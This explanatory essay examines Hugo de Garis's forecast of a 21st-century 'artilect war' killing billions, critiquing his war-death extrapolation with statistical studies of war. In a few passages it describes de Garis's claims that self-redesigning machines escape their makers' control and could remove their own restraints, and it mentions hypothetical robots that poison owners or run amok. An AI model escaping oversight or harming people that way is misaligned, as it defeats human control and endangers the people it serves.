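# Hugo de Garis's "gigadeath" estimate: the forecast of a war over godlike AI that kills billions

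## What de Garis claimed, and when

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian artificial intelligence researcher, known outside his field mainly for a forecast about war. He expects humanity to divide during the 21st century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people, and he expects the two sides to fight. He has forecast a conflict since 1989, and since about 2000 he has put its death toll in the billions, which he calls "gigadeath". His confidence that the war will happen varies from text to text, and sometimes within a single one.

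De Garis thought his own research was helping to cause the danger. He had studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics before turning to AI at 40. For his doctorate in Brussels he evolved neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) instead of designing them. He started with a batch of random networks, let each one steer a pair of simulated stick legs, kept the networks whose legs walked furthest, and made the next batch from slightly altered copies of those. In Japan in the 1990s he moved this procedure onto special chips, hoping to wire thousands of evolved networks together into an "artificial brain". He recounts in *The Artilect War* (2001), a web draft of the book he published four years later, that he began announcing in 1993 that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In 2001 his team was only starting to design one with nearly 100 million.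 He took the project to Belgium, the United States and finally China. Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis*, written during de Garis's time in Belgium, quotes him as saying "I feel I am part of the problem", and he concluded that he had a duty to warn the public.

### Artilects, Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In *The Artilect War* (2008), a conference paper with the same title as the book, he groups people by what they want done about such machines. Cosmists want to build them and accept the risk that they will exterminate humanity. Terrans want nobody ever to build them and would in the end kill to prevent it. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. He calls the political question of whether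 humans or artilects should be the leading species "species dominance". He expects it to dominate this century's politics as the question of who should own capital dominated the politics of the previous two.

The Cyborgs are a late addition, and they change little. Some people hope that humans could avoid the conflict by becoming artilects together. In the 2001 draft, de Garis calls this naive because it would work only if everybody converted at the same rate. He estimates that a computer the size of a grain of sugar, built at the atomic scale, could exceed the brain's capacity by a factor of trillions. A Terran would therefore see a person with such a grain in her head as an "artilect in human disguise". In the war he forecasts, the Terrans count the Cyborgs among the Cosmists and try to kill both.

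An older and more important restriction on the word "artilect" appears in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989. De Garis accepts that engineers will build machines that are clearly intelligent and entirely obedient, but he does not count these as artilects. An artilect in his sense redesigns itself by trial and error, keeps the changes that work, and soon becomes impossible for its makers to understand, so nobody can know whether it will go on caring about people. He thought the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which bind robots to protect and obey humans, were useless for a machine that makes random changes to itself. This definition settles whether people can keep very capable machines under control, which many researchers treat as an open technical question. Someone who thinks people can will find the choice between Cosmist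 and Terran much less forced than he does.

### The arithmetic behind "godlike"

The phrase "trillions of trillions" comes from a comparison of hardware. In the 2008 paper, de Garis says the brain has 10^11 neurons, each connected to about 10^4 others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bit operations a second. He compares this with a hand-held device that stores one bit on every atom. It would have about 10^24 atoms, and if each can switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the total is 10^39 operations a second. He rounds this up to 10^40, which is 10^24 times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52, or 10^36 times the brain's rate.

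These numbers are loose. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, de Garis (2001) gives the asteroid 10^55 operations a second, but the atom count and switching speed he states there multiply to only 10^51. He also expected chips to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, and no hand-held device has come near that. The gap he claims is so wide that a few powers of ten hardly matter, and the weak point of his argument is elsewhere.

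De Garis concedes this in his essay for Kurzweil, writing that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and calling them prerequisites. The 2008 paper notes that the best supercomputers of the day already came close to his figure for the brain and were nowhere near intelligent by human standards. He thought the missing element was knowledge of how brains work, which molecule-sized instruments would eventually supply. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose hold that a conscious, intelligent machine needs more than computation. De Garis replies in the 2001 draft that nature already assembles molecules into conscious, intelligent beings every time a baby grows, so science can learn to copy the process.

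That is a reasonable argument for machines at the human level. It doesn't support the further claim of 10^24 times the human level, which rests on the hardware ratio alone, and he has already agreed that hardware is not intelligence. The forecast of war may still hold, because it depends on many people believing that machines are about to far surpass them, and a modest lead over human ability could be enough to persuade them.

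### A Cosmist who warns against Cosmists

De Garis puts himself in both camps. In the 2001 draft he writes, "So publicly I'm Terran," and then, "Privately I'm Cosmist." For about ten years he had set out the two cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to make a choice that he would not make himself. He explains the choice he then made with a story about a visitor with godlike technology who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can ever evolve into a many-celled creature. As a result, there are never any plants or animals, and there is no Beethoven. He thinks most people would call that a tragedy, even though the rise of many-celled life was bad for a great many bacteria, and he thinks refusing to build artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind. In the essay for Kurzweil's website, de Garis values a single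 artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so the loss of the whole human species would hardly matter by comparison. He admits that this sounds monstrous in human terms.

De Garis says he spoke up because he is not a thoroughgoing Cosmist, who would have kept quiet and carried on building. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he writes that he lived for years with the effects of genocide on a family. He would like history to remember him as the "father of the artificial brain" and dreads being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". So he wants people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists in time, if most of them choose to. In 2001 he expected robots to do dull and dangerous work for another 30 to 40 years without threatening anybody, and he thought halting research before then would be premature.

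In the draft, de Garis also suggests a less lofty motive. In the 1980s he campaigned for men's liberation in the European media, appeared more than 150 times, and learned, he says, that he could push a new ideology to the press. He says he tells this story to help explain his campaign over artilects. So the forecast comes from a man who was building the thing he feared, wanted it to exist and was good at getting publicity. That is a reason to look for the argument behind his more dramatic sentences and to check which of them he repeated, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

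### From 1989 to 2026

De Garis predicted the conflict before he estimated its death toll. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in *AI Magazine*, De Garis (1989) predicted that the question of the dominant species would probably be the main issue in 21st-century politics, and called for a world conference on it. In an essay written in May of that year, he named the two sides "Cosmists" and "Terras" and foresaw a bitter ideological conflict between them "taking on a planetary and military scale", but did not say how many people it would kill. The essay mentions billions of deaths only in connection with nuclear war. De Garis compares the AI researchers of the late 1980s with the physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard, just after the uranium atom was split, about a war that could kill billions. Readers who confuse the two wars could easily date the gigadeath estimate more than a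 decade too early.

He was also less resigned in 1989. He hoped that the prospect of artilects might push countries to form a skeleton world government that could impose a ban or a moratorium. If that failed, he wrote, "there may be a way out". The Cosmists could be shipped to a distant planet to build their machines there, though he saw that Terran politicians might fear the artilects' return. He also gave a shorter timetable, expecting humanity to face the decision within 20 to 50 years, or by 2039 at the latest. In his later texts, the war comes after 2050.

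The date when he first predicted that the war would kill billions is harder to establish. *Wired* magazine profiled him in August 1997 under the headline "The Architect of Man's Demise", so he already had a reputation for gloom, but the headline doesn't show that he had estimated the deaths from a war between humans. In an article for Times Higher Education, from about the end of 1999, he warned that godlike brains "may decide to exterminate us" but didn't mention a war or a death toll. The omission is only weak evidence that he had not yet made the estimate, since most of that short article is about chips.

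De Garis was using the word "gigadeath" by the spring of 2000. On 22 June 2000, Bryan Moss (2000) copied a notice from de Garis's website into an internet mailing list post titled *Hugo de Garis*. The notice was about a Discovery Channel film on "the Prospects of a Gigadeath Artilect War". De Garis wrote in it that filming had ended in mid-April and that he expected a broadcast in June, so he must have written it between those dates. It is uncertain whether he had used the term before then, in lectures or on earlier versions of his site.

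Two texts from 2001 set out the forecast in full. The essay for Kurzweil's website, dated 26 February, extrapolates the death tolls of past conflicts to the late 21st century and arrives at "gigadeaths". In 1989 de Garis had seen a way out, but he now writes that he can see none, "so relentless is the logic". In the web draft, which is gloomier, he calls it "almost certain" that the dispute will lead to a major war in the second half of the century. He adds that, with only several billion people on Earth, a toll in the billions would mean humanity killing itself off, or nearly, to avoid being killed off by artilects. Yet a few paragraphs later he says only that the rise of massive AI will "probably" lead to such a war. Both phrases come from the draft, which is labelled a second version and is a separate text from the book published in 2005.

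The 2008 conference paper condenses the book's theme, but the strength of its claim varies. In the abstract and introduction, de Garis writes that the war *will* kill billions. Later, he writes that the species dominance issue "may lead to" a war on that scale, and in the next section he calls a major war "likely". He gives no percentage for any of these claims, so the paper leaves unclear how probable he thought the war was.

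He is more consistent about the size of the toll. The 2008 paper describes gigadeath as the characteristic number of deaths in *any* major war of the late 21st century. The billions thus come from the date and the weapons, and artilects are only the reason for fighting. The Terrans plan to purge millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs, and the larger toll follows when the Cosmists, armed and expecting the attack, hit back. The figure is therefore an estimate of the deaths if a major war broke out, and it leaves open how likely that war is. De Garis usually presents the forecast of war and the estimate of its toll as a single prophecy, but they need separate evidence, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

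He retired in 2010 but kept giving interviews. Around 2012, in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he still listed species dominance as the major issue of the century. In June 2026, a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, introduced a new 90-minute interview with him. The post still describes the artilect war as a future conflict between people who want to build godlike machines and people who see those machines as a threat to human existence, but it gives no date, probability or death toll. He has evidently not disowned the idea, but the summary is not in his own words, so it doesn't show whether he would still predict billions of deaths.

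## How he reached "billions", and whether the arithmetic holds

De Garis took the figure of billions from a graph of past wars. The version in the 2008 paper runs from 1800 to 2100 and shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The fourth entry is his forecast, "Artilect War, Billions". He states no growth rate, equation or margin of error. In the 2001 draft, he tells readers who find gigadeath hard to believe to extrapolate the trend themselves.

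Artilects are only the reason for fighting, so the same extrapolation would give the same billions of deaths for a war over Taiwan or fresh water in 2090. People who study war are therefore better placed to check the number than people who study AI.

De Garis supports the graph with a total for the 20th century that changes from text to text. In the essay for Kurzweil's website, he says that about 200 million people died for political reasons in that century, in wars, purges and genocides. By 2008 he says 300 million. He cites no source for either number and doesn't explain the extra 100 million. The total also includes killing outside war, while the graph covers only major wars. The scientist Vaclav Smil, in *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, puts the deaths that Stalin and Mao inflicted on their own populations above 70 million, even on the most conservative estimates. Those deaths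 are about a third of de Garis's lower total and don't belong on a graph of major wars.

### Redoing the extrapolation

De Garis doesn't say how he drew his line, so the calculations here and in the table are a reconstruction from his points, with each war dated by the year it ended. If deaths grew by the same percentage every year from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 (the middle of his range), they doubled about every 21 years. Another 145 years at that rate gives about 9 billion in 2090. The table shows how that result changes with different inputs.

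| Earlier war | Its toll | Second World War toll | Type of line | Toll in 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 1 million | 50 million | constant percentage growth | 4 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 1 million | 75 million | constant percentage growth | 9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 1 million | 100 million | constant percentage growth | 17 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 1 million | 75 million | straight line | 160 million |
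| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 3.5 million | 75 million | constant percentage growth | 2.3 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars (1815) | 5 million | 75 million | constant percentage growth | 1.5 billion |
| Taiping war (1864) | 20 million | 75 million | constant percentage growth | 800 million |
| First World War (1918) | 20 million | 75 million | constant percentage growth | 90 billion |

De Garis's arithmetic is correct if war deaths grow exponentially, since his own data points then lead to billions. An exponential curve also fits his figure for the First World War better than a straight line does. He gives 20 million deaths, compared with about 31 million on the curve and about 60 million on the line.

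If war deaths kept growing exponentially, they would soon exceed the world's population. The United Nations expects roughly 10 billion people in 2090, so the middle estimate would kill nearly everybody and the high one would kill more people than exist. Measuring deaths as a share of the population leads to the same problem. A million deaths in 1815 was about 0.1% of humanity, and 75 million in 1945 was about 3%. Growth at that pace passes 100% in the 2070s. The near-extinction this implies, which de Garis took as a tragic result of the trend, is better evidence that the growth has to slow at some point, though three data points are too few to show when.

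On the middle estimate, the same curve puts the death toll of a major war in 2026 at about 1.1 billion. Anyone who finds that too high for a typical major war today has no reason to trust the curve for 2090.

### Which wars are on the graph

De Garis starts from a low death toll, which makes the growth look steeper. *Arguable Precedence for the World Wars of the Twentieth Century* (Silaghi-Dumitrescu, 2018) uses 3.5 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars. That figure lowers the middle estimate for 2090 from 9 billion to 2.3 billion, which is still gigadeath, but only just.

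Leaving out the Taiping war, a rebellion against China's Qing dynasty from 1851 to 1864, matters more. Smil puts its death toll at about 20 million, which would place it level with the First World War on de Garis's graph, but half a century earlier. The line would then climb steeply to 1864, stay flat until 1918 and climb again to 1945, and few people would confidently extend a line of that shape.

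His choice of wars is also a problem. Each war on the graph is deadlier than the one before it, and a list of record-breakers rises even if wars in general are not getting deadlier, because the longer one waits, the more likely an exceptionally bad war becomes. No war since 1945 has set a new record. The deadliest killed a few million people each, and de Garis leaves them all out. He could answer that they were not major wars in his sense, but then his trend has had no new data for 81 years, during which it should have risen about fifteenfold.

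Silaghi-Dumitrescu argues that the rise in war deaths comes mostly from population growth. By his figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed 0.4% of the people then alive, the Taiping war 1.6% and the First World War 1.12%. The Mongol conquests of the 13th and 14th centuries killed about 7%. The major wars of the 19th century together killed about 3% of that century's average population, against 1.8% for the 20th. He uses minimum estimates throughout, including 40 million deaths for the Second World War. Using de Garis's 75 million instead raises the 20th-century figure to 2.7%, which is still no increase on the 19th. If the long-run pattern holds, Silaghi-Dumitrescu expects hundreds of millions of war deaths in the 21st century, far more than in the 20th but well short of gigadeath.

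His older figures are shaky, as he partly admits. For example, the figure of 36 million deaths in China's Three Kingdoms period comes from incomplete censuses and may be several times too high. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), also objects to dividing war deaths by world population, because this assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become proportionally more violent. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that war has become less deadly, but they do show that de Garis's rising line depends on counting total deaths while the world's population was growing.

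### The argument from weapons

De Garis has a better argument than the graph. He says a war fought with 21st-century weapons will have casualties to match, and in the 2001 draft he describes some of those weapons. The Cosmists, hiding on an asteroid, might develop "nano-plagues" that destroy human brains, or tiny self-copying robots that eat all the plants. Billions might also starve in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need. If a weapon can kill billions, a single war could kill that many regardless of the trend in earlier wars.

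Nobody has built the plagues or the plant-eating robots, though he expected well-developed nanotechnology by 2020 to 2030. Nuclear weapons are a fairer test because they exist. Smil reports Cold War estimates of hundreds of millions of deaths from an all-out exchange between the superpowers, including its long aftermath. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion, mostly by starvation. Other modellers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to dim the sun for years, and the toll depends heavily on that. Even so, a war that kills billions looks physically possible with existing weapons.

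This is good evidence that a major war *could* kill billions. De Garis makes the stronger claim that billions is the typical toll, and the nuclear age is evidence against it. War deaths fell after 1945, even though weapons became capable of killing far more people. The leaders who had the most destructive weapons had good reason not to use them. De Garis imagines Terrans and Cosmists in a new "balance of nuclear terror", and the first such balance ended without a nuclear exchange.

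Destructive power also does not always grow. The Soviet Union had nearly 45,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and the United States had 32,000 in 1966. By January 2006, according to Smil, Russia had about 16,000 and the United States just over 10,000. The remaining stockpiles could still destroy most large cities, so the reduction may not have made the worst case much less severe. But it shows that governments can decide to own fewer weapons, which de Garis's line does not account for.

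### What war researchers do instead

Researchers who want to know how bad a war could get usually fit a distribution to all wars above some size, rather than drawing a line through the largest ones. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson began this work in the mid-20th century and proposed a power law, under which very large wars are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Clauset illustrates the difference with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. War sizes vary in a similar way, since the median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

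Those are battle deaths, which leave out most civilians. Clauset took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fitted a power law to those with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −1.53, so wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. New wars began at a steady average rate of one every 1.91 years. If neither pattern changes, there is a 43% chance in any century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

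Clauset then asked whether the history of war shows any trend. He simulated many alternative histories by keeping the years in which wars started and drawing their sizes at random from the real record. Ten large wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, started between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. About 11% of the simulations had a cluster at least as violent as the first, and about 62% had a calm at least as long and quiet as the second. So both the world wars and the peace that followed could be due to chance, with no change in the underlying risk. The present calm would have to last about another century before it counted as strong evidence that war has become less likely.

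Clauset's result is a problem for de Garis as well as for optimists. De Garis treats the rise in war deaths up to 1945 as a trend that will continue, but Clauset shows that a process with no trend can produce similar runs. A power law does allow for a war that kills billions, as a rare extreme.

According to the magazine Nautilus, Clauset estimates that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of a wait under 400 years. Both figures assume that the calm since 1945 doesn't reflect a lasting change. A constant yearly risk with that median would add up to about 4% by 2100, but the 5% chance of such a war within 400 years implies a risk closer to 1%. There is too little data to tell which is more accurate.

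The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached similar odds in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, where he stressed how easily a small war can grow. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he calculated that any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. On his curve, each war has a 1 in 200 chance of at least twice the battle deaths of the Second World War, and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion, roughly the world's population. If a new war starts every two years, the chances of at least one such war between 2023 and 2100 are about 18% and 1.2%, respectively.

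De Garis's threshold of a billion deaths lies between those two sizes. Braumoeller counts about 17 million battle deaths in the Second World War, so twice that is roughly 33 million. A power law through 33 million and 8 billion gives each war about a 9 in 10,000 chance of reaching a billion battle deaths, or about a 3% chance of such a war by 2100. Braumoeller's probability for 8 billion is a minimum, and if the true probability is double that, the chance of a billion by 2100 rises to about 5%.

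De Garis also counts civilians, which raises the odds. By his middle figure, the Second World War killed about 4.5 people for every battle death. At that ratio, a future war would reach a billion deaths with only about 220 million battle deaths, and the chance of that by 2100 is about 7%. These estimates are rough interpolations, but even the highest is far too low to make gigadeath the usual result of a major war.

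### How far to trust the tail

All these odds are extrapolations to wars larger than any that has happened. Clauset and two co-authors found in 2009 that a lognormal distribution, whose long tail thins out faster than a power law's, fits the war data about as well. The two distributions give similar odds for a war the size of Korea but very different odds for one that kills a billion people. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who studied violent conflicts over two thousand years, found in 2016 a tail so heavy that the average size of a war is infinite unless one sets an upper limit, such as the population of the world. A pure power law has no such limit, so it assigns a probability even to a war with 50 billion dead.

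There are three reasons to expect the curve to drop before it reaches everybody: remote populations are hard to kill, armies run short of supplies, and governments may look for a way out as losses mount. Weapons that spread by themselves, or that ruin harvests everywhere, would weaken all three. The estimates of a few percent are therefore reasonable guesses and could be several times too high or too low.

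Newer work looks at how wars grow, which is more informative about the tail than fitting another curve. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. They found that large wars get large mainly by escalating, and that their duration explains little. Yearly deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even hundredfold as to fall by the same factor. But civil wars that had become very large tended to calm down, while wars between states showed no such tendency and remained at risk of growing further. The evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 yearly changes from 18 wars.

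It matters which kind of war de Garis has in mind, and he describes both. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists, which is a civil war on a planetary scale. In the 2001 draft, the Earth faces an armed Cosmist colony in the asteroid belt, which is closer to a war between states. Past wars give some reason to hope that the first kind would subside before it killed billions, but much less reason to hope so for the second. Even that hope is based on civil wars inside single countries, where the killing lasted months or years and people had time to stop. If either side used a weapon that kills billions within days, there would be no time for the fighting to subside.

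## Would a dispute over building AI become a war?

De Garis's estimate depends on a war happening, and his account of why people would start one is stronger than his graph. If artilects might exterminate humanity, anyone who builds one risks billions of lives. Terrans could therefore see killing a few million Cosmists as self-defence. In the 2001 draft, de Garis compares it to shooting a burglar who has started killing one's family.

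With about 8 billion people alive, a purge that killed 5 million would save more lives than it took, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. De Garis's Terrans don't make this calculation. They think nobody can estimate the risk, so they refuse to accept any.

In the 2008 paper, de Garis also argues that the Terrans must strike before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because humans will lose any fight against them. The draft gives the Terrans about an even chance against the Cosmists and none against artilects. But the Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves.

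James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two sides may fight even though both would be better off with a deal, if one is getting stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The Cosmists are in a worse position than a rising state, because they would have to make that promise on behalf of machines they can't predict.

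However, the argument works only if the strike kills relatively few people. If the Terrans expect a war that kills 4 billion people, it has to cut the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points to save as many lives as it takes. The prospect of gigadeath is thus a strong reason for them not to start. De Garis could answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, that fanatics don't weigh expected deaths, or that the Terrans would underestimate their enemy. Any of these could be true, but the last two make the war a blunder, which is much harder to forecast than a war that follows inevitably from the Terrans' reasoning.

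### From household robots to war

In the 2001 draft, people buy robots to clean their homes, teach their children and keep them company. At first everyone jokes about how badly the machines talk, but each year's model is better, and owners begin to wonder how clever the next ones will be. By then the industry is too profitable to stop easily. The American and Chinese armed forces also want intelligent weapons, and their governments protect the laboratories even from a hostile majority of voters.

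Terran hate groups then start sabotaging companies and assassinating their bosses. Most people still tolerate the machines until something goes badly wrong. De Garis's examples are a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots that run out of control, and a stock market crash that puts millions out of work. After one or more of these accidents, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. A country that depends on its robot industry (his example is Japan) may refuse, and the others may impose an embargo on it. Governments that enforce the ban spy on people's homes in case somebody is building an artilect there. He thinks every government will probably adopt Terran policies eventually.

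A few hundred Cosmists then move to an asteroid, posing as miners or as a religious order, and work on artilects and a secret weapon. When people on Earth discover them and threaten to destroy the colony, the Cosmists threaten Earth in return. De Garis calls this part speculation and says the details of how the war breaks out don't matter much to him.

His 2008 version is shorter and has no accident, ban or asteroid. Political parties form around the question, assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and arsonists attack robot factories. The Terrans then seize a world government, which de Garis expects to exist by mid-century, and begin their purge. The ending of the longer version requires a self-sufficient colony in space, while this one requires a world government, and there is no sign of either yet.

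In both versions, people fight each other. De Garis told Bruno Bayley in a Vice interview that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart. Since the war depends on what people believe, it could happen even if artilects would have been harmless.

The draft also lists eight ways the catastrophe might be avoided, and de Garis's reason for rejecting one of them conflicts with his forecast of billions of deaths. In that scenario, the Cosmists flee into deep space and build their artilects, which then leave the solar system. He thinks this unlikely because the billions of people on Earth would have far more brainpower than the colony and would invent a missile fast enough to catch it. But that war would kill the colonists and hardly anyone else. For billions to die, the colony would have to develop a better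 weapon than the whole Earth could. De Garis supposes this two chapters earlier, and he doesn't reconcile the two accounts.

Another way the dispute could end without billions of deaths is for the Terrans to kill a few million Cosmists before they can organise. De Garis objects that the Cosmists would see the danger at least as early as the Terrans. Perhaps they would, but they would also need an army, and without one the toll would stay in the millions. De Garis and Halioris (2009) avoid these problems by making a weaker claim, that the debate "has the potential to cause conflict on a global scale".

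### The critics and his replies

J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, debated de Garis at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), Hall held that the rise of AI would create a utopia. He had argued in his 2007 book *Beyond AI* that engineers could give machines a conscience, and that such machines might behave better than people. In the 2001 draft, de Garis answers such proposals with his objection to Asimov's laws, and adds that a clever enough machine could remove its restraints. In the 2026 interview, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, he was impressed by current AI but still doubted that humans could guarantee control over self-improving machines.

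Even if Hall is right about the machines, the Terrans might still attack out of fear. But de Garis expects the public to tolerate clever machines as long as they hurt nobody, so a long record of safe machines would ease that fear, and the Terrans would lose much of their support.

Kurzweil, who argued with de Garis in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, expects people to merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that tiny devices in the brain would gradually extend human thinking until nobody could clearly separate human from machine. There would then be no separate species to fear. De Garis replies that a sizeable part of humanity will refuse to merge. He imagines a mother who has her newborn's brain enhanced and finds that only about a trillionth of its capacity is left for human thoughts, so that in effect she has killed her child. In the 2008 paper he adds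 that more Cyborgs in daily life would frighten the Terrans and lead them to launch their first strike sooner.

Some people would certainly refuse. But the story of the baby assumes that an implant turns a person into an artilect all at once. De Garis concedes in the draft that the human and artificial parts would contribute comparable amounts during a transition. If that stage lasted decades, people could gradually get used to their neighbours' implants. He finds the possibility that everyone converts "harder to judge" than his other ways to avoid the war, and this is one of the few places where he doesn't sound sure the war will happen.

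Goertzel also wants artilects to be built, but he disputes de Garis's forecast of war. De Garis has said that they both see humanity as a stepping stone to artilects but differ over the politics, because Goertzel expects the change to be peaceful.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads the forecast as a religious apocalypse in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Like such an apocalypse, it has two irreconcilable camps fighting a final war, after which godlike beings may inherit the universe. De Garis would probably not object to the comparison, since he calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion". The comparison doesn't refute him, because believers have fought many real wars, but it does raise the suspicion that he took the two camps from the genre and not from observation. He partly confirms this in the draft, where he says he paints the division in black and white "for dramatic effect"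 and expects most people to hold some mixture of the two views. He thinks the mixture won't help, because humanity must eventually either build artilects or not, but people with mixed feelings would be harder to recruit for a war of extermination.

### How evenly people divide

De Garis's evidence for two large camps comes from his lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. This made him gloomier, because he thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

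People who attend lectures on building artificial brains are not a representative sample of humanity, and de Garis doesn't say how many lectures he gave or how many people voted. He didn't trust the result either. He predicts in the draft that when the choice becomes real, fear will push most people to the Terran side.

Polls are closer to that prediction than to the lecture votes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited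 than concerned.

Not everyone in those majorities is a Terran, though. Someone who wants proof of safety first would accept superhuman AI if it were proved safe, and de Garis has no name for such people. He thinks the proof is impossible, so he would probably count them as Terrans, but they may disagree and settle for tests, licences and delays.

Lopsided public opinion makes a war between evenly matched sides less likely, because the majority can get its way by voting and the minority has few soldiers. This fits the 2001 scenario up to the ban, which the Terrans win politically. After that, the scenario depends on a small group of rich and brilliant Cosmists acquiring weapons that can threaten a planet.

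### How much time the quarrel would have

De Garis accepts that his forecast would fail if AI progressed suddenly. His "climbing time" is the period between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and a sharp rise in that intelligence. If it is less than about five years, the two camps have no time to form and there is no artilect war, although humans might still have to fight the machines. If it is ten years, he thinks the debate could turn into a war. He didn't expect the climb to start before 2030, and he doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within 50 years of when he wrote.

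De Garis was too cautious about how fast AI would progress. By December 2026, AI systems could talk fluently about almost anything and often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers built them by training very large neural networks on text and other data, without the detailed knowledge of brains that he had thought essential. He had admitted in 2001 that he was assuming slow progress and might be wrong.

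The starting date of the climb is a matter of judgement. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, his five years end in late 2027 and his ten in 2032. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. That is still far from the take-off within seconds that de Garis thought possible once machines were clever enough, but it is an earlier stage of the same process.

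By de Garis's own rule, there would be no artilect war if take-off came before 2028. Slower progress would leave time for one, but probably in the 2030s, when the Cosmists would have no asteroid colony and the Terrans would have no world government to seize. De Garis also couldn't take the death toll from a graph extended to the end of the century. A late-century war would require progress to stall for decades just short of artilects, with the public frightened the whole time.

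### Why most quarrels over technology stay political

People have hated new technologies before. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, until the government sent in troops and hanged some of the leaders. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, hoping to start a revolt against industrial society, but none followed. The long disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified crops took place mostly in elections, courts and regulatory agencies.

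De Garis could reply that none of these threatened the whole species. Nuclear weapons did, or at least many campaigners against them thought so. Those campaigners marched, lobbied and sometimes broke into military bases, but they didn't try to kill everyone who built warheads. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a first strike on the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, but the American government, which had the means, decided against it.

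One reason for this restraint is that opponents of a technology can usually get part of what they want without fighting. The ban in de Garis's scenario permits machines up to a certain level of intelligence, and people can bargain over that level, even though he says the choice over artilects is binary. The two sides also tend to live in the same towns and serve in the same armies, so neither has its own force. When a few extremists turn violent, the police usually arrest them, and most of their side disowns them.

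De Garis likes to compare the dispute he predicts with the one over who should own capital. That dispute killed millions of people in revolutions, civil wars, and wars such as those in Korea and Vietnam, where governments and armies backed each side. Even then, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly. So the comparison supports him only if Terrans and Cosmists come to control different armies, but in his 2001 scenario nearly every government ends up on the same side.

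Limits on AI would also be easier to enforce than he feared, at least for now. He worried that people would build artilects in basements, but companies train the most capable models in data centres with huge numbers of specialised chips that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could monitor these sites without searching homes. This would ease the commitment problem, since each side could check whether the other was keeping its word. Cheaper computing could eventually make it possible to build artilects in basements.

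### What had happened by the end of 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It hasn't become law. In de Garis's account, the public demands a ban after an accident frightens them. Sanders and Casar proposed theirs even though no single disaster had turned most people against the industry. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the issue can enter ordinary politics early.

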